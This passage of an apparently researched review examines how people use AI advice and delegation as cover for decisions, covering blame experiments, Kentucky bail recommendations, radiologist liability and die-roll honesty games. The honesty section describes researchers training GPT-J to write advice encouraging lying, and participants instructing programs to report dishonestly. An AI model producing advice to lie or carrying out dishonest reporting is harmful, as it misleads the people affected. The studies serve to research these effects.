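Managers who saw the AI as socially competent did seem more willing to use it as a scapegoat. They adjusted the blamable AI's forecast by 4.48 per cent, compared with 6.85 per cent for those who did not see it that way. This result is weaker still (p = 0.071), and the published averages imply that only about 12 of the 33 managers with a blamable AI were in the socially competent group. The label "socially competent" also overstates what was measured, which was how comfortable managers felt interacting with the adviser, using questions from a scale of negative attitudes towards robots. Managers answered these questions after making their forecasts, so some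 may have reported more comfort because they had just relied on the adviser.

### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

Unlike the managers in that experiment, the 806 participants in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (Gazit, Arazy and Hertz, 2023; erratum 2025) could choose their adviser. They imagined making a medical or a financial decision, rated how responsible a human and an algorithmic adviser would be, and then picked one to consult. Some also read a disclaimer that the adviser bore no responsibility, which was meant to stop them from sharing it with the adviser.

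Participants considered the human adviser more responsible than the algorithm. The more responsible they considered the human, the more likely they were to choose that adviser, even after Gazit and colleagues controlled for how competent each adviser seemed. The disclaimer reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the human but not to the algorithm, perhaps because they had never expected the algorithm to take much responsibility. If people think about chatbots the same way, a provider's warning to check the answers will hardly change how much cover users expect.

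But only the disclaimer was randomly assigned, so the link between responsibility ratings and the choice of adviser is a correlation. People who already favoured human advisers may have rated them higher on everything. Participants also gave the ratings just before they chose, which may have made them think more about responsibility, and none of them faced the consequences of the decision.

In a meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association, people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to act on it, but rated AI advice as equally valid when they were only bystanders. This fits the idea that responsibility matters, because bystanders have none to share. The summary gives a different explanation, at least for health plans, that people see human advisers as more empathetic and trust them more.

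So a person who mainly wants cover may prefer a human adviser to an AI system. If so, the manager's use of a chatbot is weak evidence that she wanted an excuse, since she could have asked a colleague in human resources. But a colleague might have disagreed, asked about the leave codes or refused to be quoted.

### The habit of passing the buck

People who routinely leave decisions to others may also leave them to chatbots. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 online volunteers to sort ten statements about food into facts and myths for an imaginary pamphlet on children's health. The volunteers could answer each one alone or click to see ChatGPT's verdict, then click again for its explanation. The researchers had prepared the verdicts in advance, and four of the ten available to each volunteer were wrong.

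The volunteers also completed a standard questionnaire that scores "buckpassing" from 0 to 12. High scorers looked at ChatGPT's verdict for 33 per cent of the statements, and low scorers for 25 per cent. High scorers also spent less time on the explanations and said they had relied on the AI more.

The relationship is real but small. The three decision-making styles that Mei and colleagues measured, including buckpassing, together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who looked at a verdict. The effect of buckpassing weakened and was no longer statistically significant by the conventional standard once they accounted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. Knowledge mattered far more. In that analysis, volunteers with average and above-average knowledge differed about as much in whether they looked as volunteers at opposite ends of the buckpassing scale.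 People mostly looked when they were unsure of the answer, as the accuracy motive predicts.

Even the buckpassing score only partly measures a wish to avoid blame. One of its items is "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me", and someone could agree with that purely to get better decisions. The volunteers also had no audience, only a results page that showed them their own score. The experiment shows that people who like to leave decisions to others consult AI somewhat more often, but it can't show that they do so to avoid blame. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Stout and others that comes closer. In it, people who expected to have to justify their travel arrangements preferred to leave them to a software agent.

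### Advice without reasons

People who want advice in order to decide well should give more weight to advice that comes with good reasons, whereas an instruction without reasons is enough for people who want to be rid of the decision. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this on 1,269 people using a moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger.

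Participants first read a question about sacrificing one life to save five, along with an answer from December 2022 in which ChatGPT advised either for or against the sacrifice. Some saw the full answer, and others only the sentence with the recommendation. Krügel and colleagues attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the percentage who then judged it right to push the stranger.

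| Adviser | Advised for, with reasons | Advised for, no reasons | Advised against, with reasons | Advised against, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moral advisor" | 75 | 78 | 18 | 19 |
| ChatGPT | 70 | 77 | 27 | 23 |

The direction of the advice shifted judgements by 43 to 59 percentage points, while the reasons made no significant difference. With samples of this size, Krügel and colleagues could have missed a small effect of reasons, but not one that accounted for much of the advice's influence.

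Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma. In their view, choosing between two bad options is distressing, so people accept any recommendation that settles the matter and then persuade themselves that it was sound. Their evidence is that people who followed the advice found it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, for advice with reasons), although the wording was identical. These people also thought ChatGPT had less moral authority, and Krügel and colleagues think they inflated the advice's plausibility to make up for that.

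Both findings have simpler explanations. The reasons may have added little because participants could think of them on their own. The question included the trade-off of one life against five, and most adults can work out the case for saving five or for not killing a stranger. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not show them foolish advice. If they had no firm opinion about a bizarre problem, a confident recommendation either way might have swayed them without relieving any distress.

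The higher plausibility ratings may reflect low expectations, since in May 2023 a sensible paragraph about ethics was more impressive from a chatbot than from a moral advisor. Participants may also have followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible. Krügel and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would mean that random assignment had failed. But they compared only people who had followed the advice, and random assignment does not make those who followed ChatGPT similar to those who followed the moral advisor. Some people might follow a moral advisor out of respect, while those who followed ChatGPT would mainly be people who found its answer convincing.

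To support the escape explanation, an experiment would need to measure distress or felt responsibility before and after the advice, or show that bare recommendations work less well on easy questions. This experiment used a single dilemma, gave everyone advice without their having to seek it, and gave participants no audience to satisfy. At most, the result concerns relief from a hard choice. The manager might also have wanted that relief if she disliked the thought of dismissing someone.

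### Explanations and responsibility

Giving reasons for advice may still affect how responsible people feel, even if it does not make the advice more persuasive. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI system made a recommendation for each car, and about half the participants also saw how the car's features had contributed to the recommendation. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

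Participants who saw explanations found the system more transparent, and those who found it more transparent held it more responsible for the outcome. Participants who held it more responsible were more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but not significantly more likely to replace a wrong answer with the AI's correct one. Over the twelve cars, participants abandoned a correct answer about once on average and corrected a wrong one about 0.6 times.

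Matschak and colleagues argue that people check less carefully once they feel that the system is partly responsible for the outcome. But random assignment supports only the first step in this argument, from explanations to perceived transparency. The next step, from transparency to responsibility, rests on a correlation between answers in the same questionnaire. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and holding the AI responsible was just 0.10, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The experiment therefore suggests a plausible way for explanations to shift responsibility, but gives little evidence that they shift it much overall.

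An AI's explanation could give a manager cover when justifying a decision to a superior, though none of these experiments tested this. A manager who says "The chatbot recommended it because he missed 19 shifts" sounds as though they had thought about the decision, while "The chatbot recommended it" is a weak justification on its own.

### Whether chatbots make better scapegoats

The AI system in Aschauer and colleagues' study was only a written description of a forecasting program. A chatbot that talks with its user might be closer to the kind of AI the managers in the study were willing to blame. Aschauer and colleagues define social competence as a combination of active listening, empathy, expressiveness and calm under criticism, and current assistants can imitate all four in conversation. More people are also likely to share the managers' comfort with the AI now that they talk to such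 systems every day.

But Aschauer and colleagues expected social competence to matter because it would help an adviser defend its recommendation to the manager's superiors. A chatbot can draft that defence, but the manager still has to present it. The firm's endorsement might matter more than the chatbot's social skills. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers could easily blame a system their superiors force them to use, even if it has few social skills. The furniture firm had licensed its chatbot, which gave the manager some of the same protection from blame.

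In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant whose first report disappoints a client. The consultant had sought help from either a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Participants reported more regret after using the AI. They also blamed the AI less than the analyst, which increased their regret at having chosen the AI. So even a named AI assistant seemed a poor scapegoat, although participants may also have regretted missing out on the analyst's expertise.

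The regret was smaller when the consultant had seen that colleagues or the boss usually asked an AI tool. People may therefore take more comfort from doing what others do than from anything about the tool.

Firms can also present AI as a colleague. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then gave managers documents containing deliberate errors to review and sign off. They told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

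Across all managers, the AI system's label had no significant effect on any main outcome. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, calling the system an employee instead of a tool reduced the share of accountability they assigned to themselves by about 9 percentage points and raised the system's share by about 8. These managers also caught fewer errors. They were a minority of the sample, split among three labels, and their firms differed from the others in size and industry, so something other than the charts may explain the effect.

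Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that employees working with humanised AI were becoming lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to it. The effect appeared only in this subgroup, so his conclusion is too broad. Reviewing a finished document is also closer to supervising delegated work than to taking advice. The managers who shifted accountability to the AI employee still asked for additional review 22 percentage points more often than those who thought a tool had written the documents. This may have been caution, or a way to share the responsibility with another person as well.

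## Judges and doctors: cover for following a recommendation, risk in overriding it

The managers who relied on a bad sales forecast to avoid blame risked little more than having to write a short justification. But a judge may lose an election after releasing someone who then kills a pedestrian, and a doctor may face a lawsuit after missing bleeding on a brain scan. Judges and doctors now get advice from software too, and a record of that advice can count against them if they override it and turn out to be wrong.

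### The cost of a visible mistake

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first pay bail. If the judge releases the wrong person, everyone can see the mistake when the defendant commits a crime or fails to appear in court, but nobody can see the mistake of setting bail that a harmless person can't pay, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show that he would have behaved. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that loan officers and mental health staff face the same imbalance, which may push them all towards harsher decisions than necessary.

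The economist Alex Albright built a model of this choice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), judges care only about damage to their reputations, and they set money bail when

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of a visible mistake.

The left side is the expected loss from demanding money, which some defendants can't pay. The right side is the expected loss from releasing the defendant without payment, which Albright calls lenient bail. A recommendation to release reduces the judge's loss from a visible mistake, because the judge can point to the recommendation if the release goes wrong.

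Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all defendants can't pay bail and that a judge receives 4 units of criticism for each detention. Setting money bail then brings 2 units on average. If a release that goes wrong brings 20 units, the judge will release anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 2/20, or 10 per cent. If a recommendation to release reduces the criticism for a mistake to 12 units, the limit rises to 2/12, or about 17 per cent. Defendants with a risk between 10 and 17 per cent are now released, although the judge's view of how dangerous they are hasn't changed.

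A recommendation can also make a mistake worse for the judge who ignores it. If the software recommends money bail, and ignoring it would raise the penalty for a bad release to 30 units, the limit falls to just under 7 per cent. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. One complaint was that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

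### Kentucky's bail judges

Researchers can rarely test this model, because software usually starts giving predictions and recommendations at the same time. In Kentucky, the predictions came first. From March 2011, court officers used a fixed checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, which gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. An officer then phoned a judge, who could learn whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more), but not the exact score. The judge decided within minutes.

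A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Judges could already hear the risk levels before the law, so if recommendations mattered only because they conveyed predictions, the law should have had no effect. It recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90 per cent of the total. This was a big change, since judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent of cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

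Albright analysed about 131,000 cases up to June 2013 and made two comparisons. The first, a difference-in-differences analysis, compared the change in lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 per cent. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, so a general shift towards leniency can't explain the result.

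The second comparison was between defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. Someone who scored 13 had almost the same record as someone who scored 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of that gap arose because judges treated a "moderate" label more gently than a "high" one, and because defendants just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. Those causes also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40 per cent on the 16 per cent rate among defendants just above the cut-off.

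The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing the prediction for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The change in label shifted the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright reports this as a 30 to 40 per cent rise for marginal cases.

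The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the two-point difference behind the 80 per cent estimate could be chance. Still, the recommendation very probably had some effect of its own. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, and judges could easily have recognised these people as low risk without software.

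### Other reasons to follow a recommendation

Albright inferred from the judges' behaviour that the recommendation had reduced the consequences they faced for mistakes, but didn't measure liability or blame. The data are evidence against the theory that recommendations only convey predictions. They fit the theory that recommendations provide cover, but also other theories.

Judges may have been following a new law, or they may have found it easier to agree than to give even a two-word reason for disagreeing. The recommendation may also have given them new information. A label such as "moderate" ranks a defendant against others without showing how likely misconduct is, so judges might have concluded that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had assumed. That conclusion can't easily explain the change for people with no risk factors, though obedience to the law can.

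If the recommendation did give judges cover, much of it probably came from the legislature. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Judges in New York City have routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. A judge who points to an elected legislature has a better excuse than one who points to a company's software, and a much better excuse than the furniture manager who points to her chatbot.

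Albright also cites a 2024 study by David Hausman, who found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman's study, unlike the Kentucky data, can't separate the two effects.

### Whether the public accepts the excuse

The legal scholar Harry Surden predicted that judges would find it safer to adopt an automated recommendation, since they could point to the score afterwards. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public would blame such judges less. In the study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. The judge decided alone in some versions, while in others an algorithm,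 a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

Judges who had followed the algorithm got slightly more blame than judges who had decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the length of the scale. Those who had overridden it got about 6 per cent more. Participants blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference, and none of these factors affected whether participants would vote for the judge.

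The increases in blame were small, and in a second experiment with 1,423 people they were even smaller and not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. In the charity game described earlier, however, selfish advice reduced the fine by a fifth. People may be stricter with judges because deciding is their job, and one participant wrote that "they hold the office".

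The second experiment gives this explanation some support. Participants who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and people who said so blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this opinion accounts for about 66 per cent of the extra blame for agreeing. But the extra blame could itself be due to chance, and this share of it amounts to less than 2 per cent of the scale. The researchers also didn't assign these opinions at random, so someone who was already angry with the judge might have been readier to say that the judge should have thought harder.

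When the judge overrode the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those who trusted them least. Most participants did not trust experts enough to blame the judge more for overriding the algorithm than for deciding alone.

### Which audience judges have in mind

The Kentucky judges may have been wrong about how the public would react to their mistakes. If they expected voters to forgive a mistake that followed a recommendation, the recommendation could have changed their decisions even if voters would not have forgiven them. Albright's model depends only on the penalty that judges expect.

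They may also have been thinking of editors, senior judges and party officials, who can do more harm to a judge's career than the average voter and may trust experts more. If those people do trust experts more, they would be among the minority who punish an override.

The survey also left out how voters learn about a case. Every participant read about the death, whereas most voters hear of a case only if a reporter or a political opponent brings it up. A judge who ignored a warning makes a better story than one who followed the usual procedure. Following a recommendation could therefore help keep judges out of the news, even if it didn't protect them once a case was reported.

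For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts about how they used risk scores. Several said they feared the news media. In one county, judges spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would be in the paper tomorrow. They worried about releasing someone who would go on to hurt people, but they faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested.

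One judge, called Judge Hall in the article, admitted that judges sometimes use the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". If a victim wants the defendant locked up, the judge can say that the court is guided by a risk assessment and that the score favours release. The judge is explaining the decision to someone in the courtroom, before anything has gone wrong. Ozer and colleagues asked strangers to judge a fatal mistake, so their results are little evidence of whether the score helps Judge Hall with an unhappy victim.

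Judges also ignored scores when it suited them. Esthappan watched one judge detain a defendant with a low score because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The same judge described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old accused of having a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Many hearings opened with a statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite" the score and then give their own view.

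These judges were describing their own habits, and some may have been reluctant to admit how much they rely on a score. But their accounts suggest that judges cite a score as an excuse only when it helps them. Esthappan also cites an evaluation by Megan Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support waned. If judges followed the recommendations for cover, that cover may have lasted only while officials supported the tool.

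In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have done and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. Most of these judges would have made better decisions by following the recommendation, even if they did so only for cover.

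The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. As Albright suggests, such events may also bring more public scrutiny and so make leniency riskier for judges.

### Doctors before a jury

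A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the circumstances. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that this standard could discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from usual treatment, because the usual treatment would be safer in court.

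Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the idea in an experiment published in 2021. As Medical Xpress (2021) reported, their scenarios varied whether an AI system recommended a standard or a non-standard drug dose and whether the doctor accepted the advice. The patient came to harm in every scenario. Participants rated whether most doctors, and a reasonable doctor, could have made the same decision. Their ratings depended on whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI.

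In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors, using answers collected in 2023 and 2024. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American courts leave the verdict to lay juries. In the scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer got worse after chemotherapy. The table shows how reasonable participants rated the doctor's decision on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, by the dose the doctor chose.

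| Who judged | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Non-standard dose, AI for it | Non-standard dose, AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

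Among Americans, choosing the dose the AI recommended raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose it was, and choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who refused the AI's recommendation of the standard dose therefore got neither increase. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, accepting earned the first increase and refusing earned the second, and participants rated the two choices about equally.

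The AI's support raised German doctors' ratings most when they judged a non-standard dose, by 0.76 points. For the standard dose, it raised their ratings by only 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. Doctors who try an unusual treatment most need cover, and other doctors seem willing to accept an AI recommendation as cover. The AI's support for the non-standard dose made no clear difference to German laypeople's ratings.

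Because the fictional doctor always consulted the AI, the experiment can't show whether following its advice makes a doctor look better, or overriding it makes a doctor look worse, than deciding without AI.

### The penalty for missing what the AI found

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment that did include a radiologist working without AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When no AI was used, 56 per cent of the jurors sided with the patient. The share was 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

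The AI's agreement helped the radiologist by about 6 points, and its disagreement hurt by almost 20. If the five groups in the experiment were about equal in size, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't. The risk to radiologists of overriding AI is therefore better established than the protection from agreeing with it.

Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors heard what share of its all-clear results were mistaken, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that hearing its error rates corrects this assumption. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want those figures in evidence.

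Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result may also matter. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up by the same group with 282 mock jurors. In every version of the case, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist missed the bleed. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

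That is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the first reading may remove most of the penalty. Perhaps jurors took that reading as proof that the radiologist had really looked. The participants who thought the judge in the drunk-driving case should have relied more on their own judgement may have wanted something similar. But a second reading takes time, and saving time is one reason to buy the software.

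### What doctors say they do

One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, since a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then face extra scans, tests and worry. Readers of brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* similarly said that the legal implications made it difficult not to follow up what the AI had flagged. False alarms could then lead to invasive procedures with complications.

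Doctors can order a follow-up for legal reasons without believing the AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, about half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two said they did when it disagreed.

Doctors also doubt that an AI recommendation would protect them. Those interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could itself be negligent. One said that following a hospital's guidelines "protects you from liability", but another said that, as the prescribing physician, "it's still 100% on me", a remark that became the title of a 2026 paper. *It's still 100% on me* reports that some doctors saw a legal risk in merely viewing a recommendation and would avoid referring to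 the tool at all if the rules were unclear. Avoiding it would leave no record of an override, though these doctors also couldn't use the advice as an excuse.

Theorists disagree about where these incentives lead. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that opaque systems encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits, because they give doctors an incentive to comply whether or not the system is accurate. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear being sued. When liability is high, they may use it too much, because the threat of liability also pushes the developer to make the AI more accurate. Tougher liability could therefore make doctors either more or less willing to defer to AI.

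### How ordinary use could change the standard of care

If most doctors start using AI, the standard of care may change. Courts used to judge doctors mainly by what other doctors customarily did. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that American and German law have moved towards a standard based on what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available. An accurate AI system that the hospital already owns could count as one of those resources.

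According to *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026), doctors may be liable both for relying on a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool. The paper also suggests that hospitals adopt protocols to shield doctors who override a recommendation after examining it critically. These protocols would reduce the penalty for overriding without giving extra cover to doctors who simply comply.

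Under a standard based on custom, deference could become self-reinforcing. If doctors begin following an AI system partly because it seems legally safer, following it could become normal practice. That would make following it safer still and overriding it riskier, even if the system had become no more accurate. Under a standard based on reasonableness, a doctor could depart from that practice and argue that the system's error rate made it reasonable to ignore the advice.

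Laypeople's standards show little sign of having changed so far. American participants in 2023 judged doctors much as participants in the experiment published in 2021 did, although AI had become far more familiar in between. In both experiments' scenarios, the hospital already used the AI, so the results can't show how people would judge a doctor whose hospital could have bought AI but hadn't.

### Predictions without recommendations

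An institution that wants people to use their own judgement could show them a prediction without a recommendation. Kentucky judges had already used risk levels in most cases, but they became much more lenient only when the legislature also said what to do about those levels. A prediction alone still informs judges, but they have to defend the decision as their own, as the furniture manager did.

An institution that wants to change decisions might prefer to give recommendations rather than predictions alone. Kentucky wanted fewer people in jail, but its judges had personal reasons to be cautious about releasing defendants. By recommending release, the legislature took a share of the responsibility for that policy. Albright stresses that choosing the cut-off is a value judgement, since the same predictions could have been used with a cut-off of 2 points or 14.

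A judge who sees a prediction without a recommendation probably has less cover, but still some. Neither Albright nor Ozer and colleagues measured how much people blame such a judge. A label can also work like a recommendation. Kentucky judges treated "moderate" and "high" differently before the law required them to, and a number such as 12 per cent might have influenced them less.

Leaving out the recommendation may not help when a prediction has one obvious response. Albright quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting a student go after software rated the student as high risk, and *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports similar worries among doctors about overruling AI in psychiatric care. The AI that found the brain bleed had only flagged the scan as abnormal, but jurors still held its finding against the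 radiologist. In such cases, having the doctor record an opinion before seeing the AI's result looks more promising than changing what the AI displays.

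## Whether AI advice and delegation make people act worse

Judges and doctors expect someone to examine their mistakes. The furniture manager might expect the same after a dismissal, but not after a slightly inflated mileage claim. If nobody will check, she needs no excuse for other people, though she may still want one for herself. Economists study this with games in which participants can gain money by lying or by giving less to a stranger, and test whether they behave worse when an AI system has advised them or acts for them.

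### Advice to lie

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, and one participant in ten, picked at random, would be paid. Nobody could know whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports average 3.5 across a large group, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

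Most participants read advice before they reported. The researchers had paid 367 other people to write it, promising some of them £3 if a reader reported honestly and others £3 if a reader reported a six. They then trained GPT-J, a small language model, on these texts and had it write its own advice of both kinds. Two coders removed unclear texts, and the researchers used 20 of each kind from each source. Some readers were told whether a person or an AI had written their advice, while others were told only that the two were equally likely. The table shows the results for those who did not know the source and for a group that got no advice.

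| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| *If everyone were honest* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

Dishonest AI advice raised the average report by 0.61 points, worth about 30 pence to someone who was paid, and human advice raised it by almost exactly as much. Most of the lies seem to have been modest. After dishonest AI advice, people who did not report a six averaged about 3.9, whereas honest reports below six would have averaged 3, so many of these people must have reported a low roll as a four or a five.

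Participants reported nearly the same average whether they knew that an AI had written the dishonest advice (4.61) or not (4.59). Those who were not told identified the source no better than chance, with 401 of 803 guessing correctly. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, would therefore not have protected these participants from bad advice.

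Honest advice did not make people more honest, but the experiment was less able to detect an improvement than a worsening. Without advice, the average was only 0.48 points above the honest level, so it had little room to fall. The confidence interval for honest AI advice includes a drop of 0.28 points, which would have removed more than half of the lying. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dishonest advice increases lying but only weak evidence that honest advice does not reduce it.

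Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results, which also held under other statistical methods. They did not repeat the experiment with new participants. Leib and colleagues had added groups whose advisers earned the same as the person they advised. These groups also lied more than people without advice, though the difference narrowly missed significance for AI advice whose source was not disclosed (p = 0.066).

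This experiment concerns advice rather than delegation. The researchers gave participants advice they had not asked for, and some participants may have concluded that the researchers did not much mind lying. An employee whose firm supplied the chatbot might draw a similar conclusion about the firm.

### Vague instructions as room for denial

A person who delegates to a machine can give it more or less explicit instructions. Suppose the manager sets up the agent that sends dismissal letters every Friday. If she tells it to dismiss anyone with more than 15 absences, including medical leave, she has put her intention in writing. If she instead tells it to reduce the cost of absences, it might dismiss the same people, but she could say she never meant it to count medical leave. She might even believe this, because she never had to think about it.

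Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can give a machine vague instructions. They argue that people often refuse to cheat because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. A person who leaves the method to the machine feels and looks less dishonest, because they never spell out the dishonest act.

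In the first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
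| A program trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest past reports to train it on | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The true rolls added up to 35, and the dial set the program's target total between 35 and 60. Even with the most dishonest setting, participants could therefore earn only 25 cents more than by being honest.

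The fall from 95 to 15 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of vagueness. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so moving it even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating. Random settings would have been "honest" 14 per cent of the time, about the share that Köbis and colleagues found. But participants were not choosing at random. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, compared with the sixth expected if they had chosen randomly among the six dishonest settings. The main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

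Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who had to write explicit rules. The researchers had not expected this drop, and vagueness can't explain it. Perhaps it is easier to write a dishonest rule for a die roll that may never happen than to see a two and report a six. Delegation itself may also have some effect, however clear the instruction.

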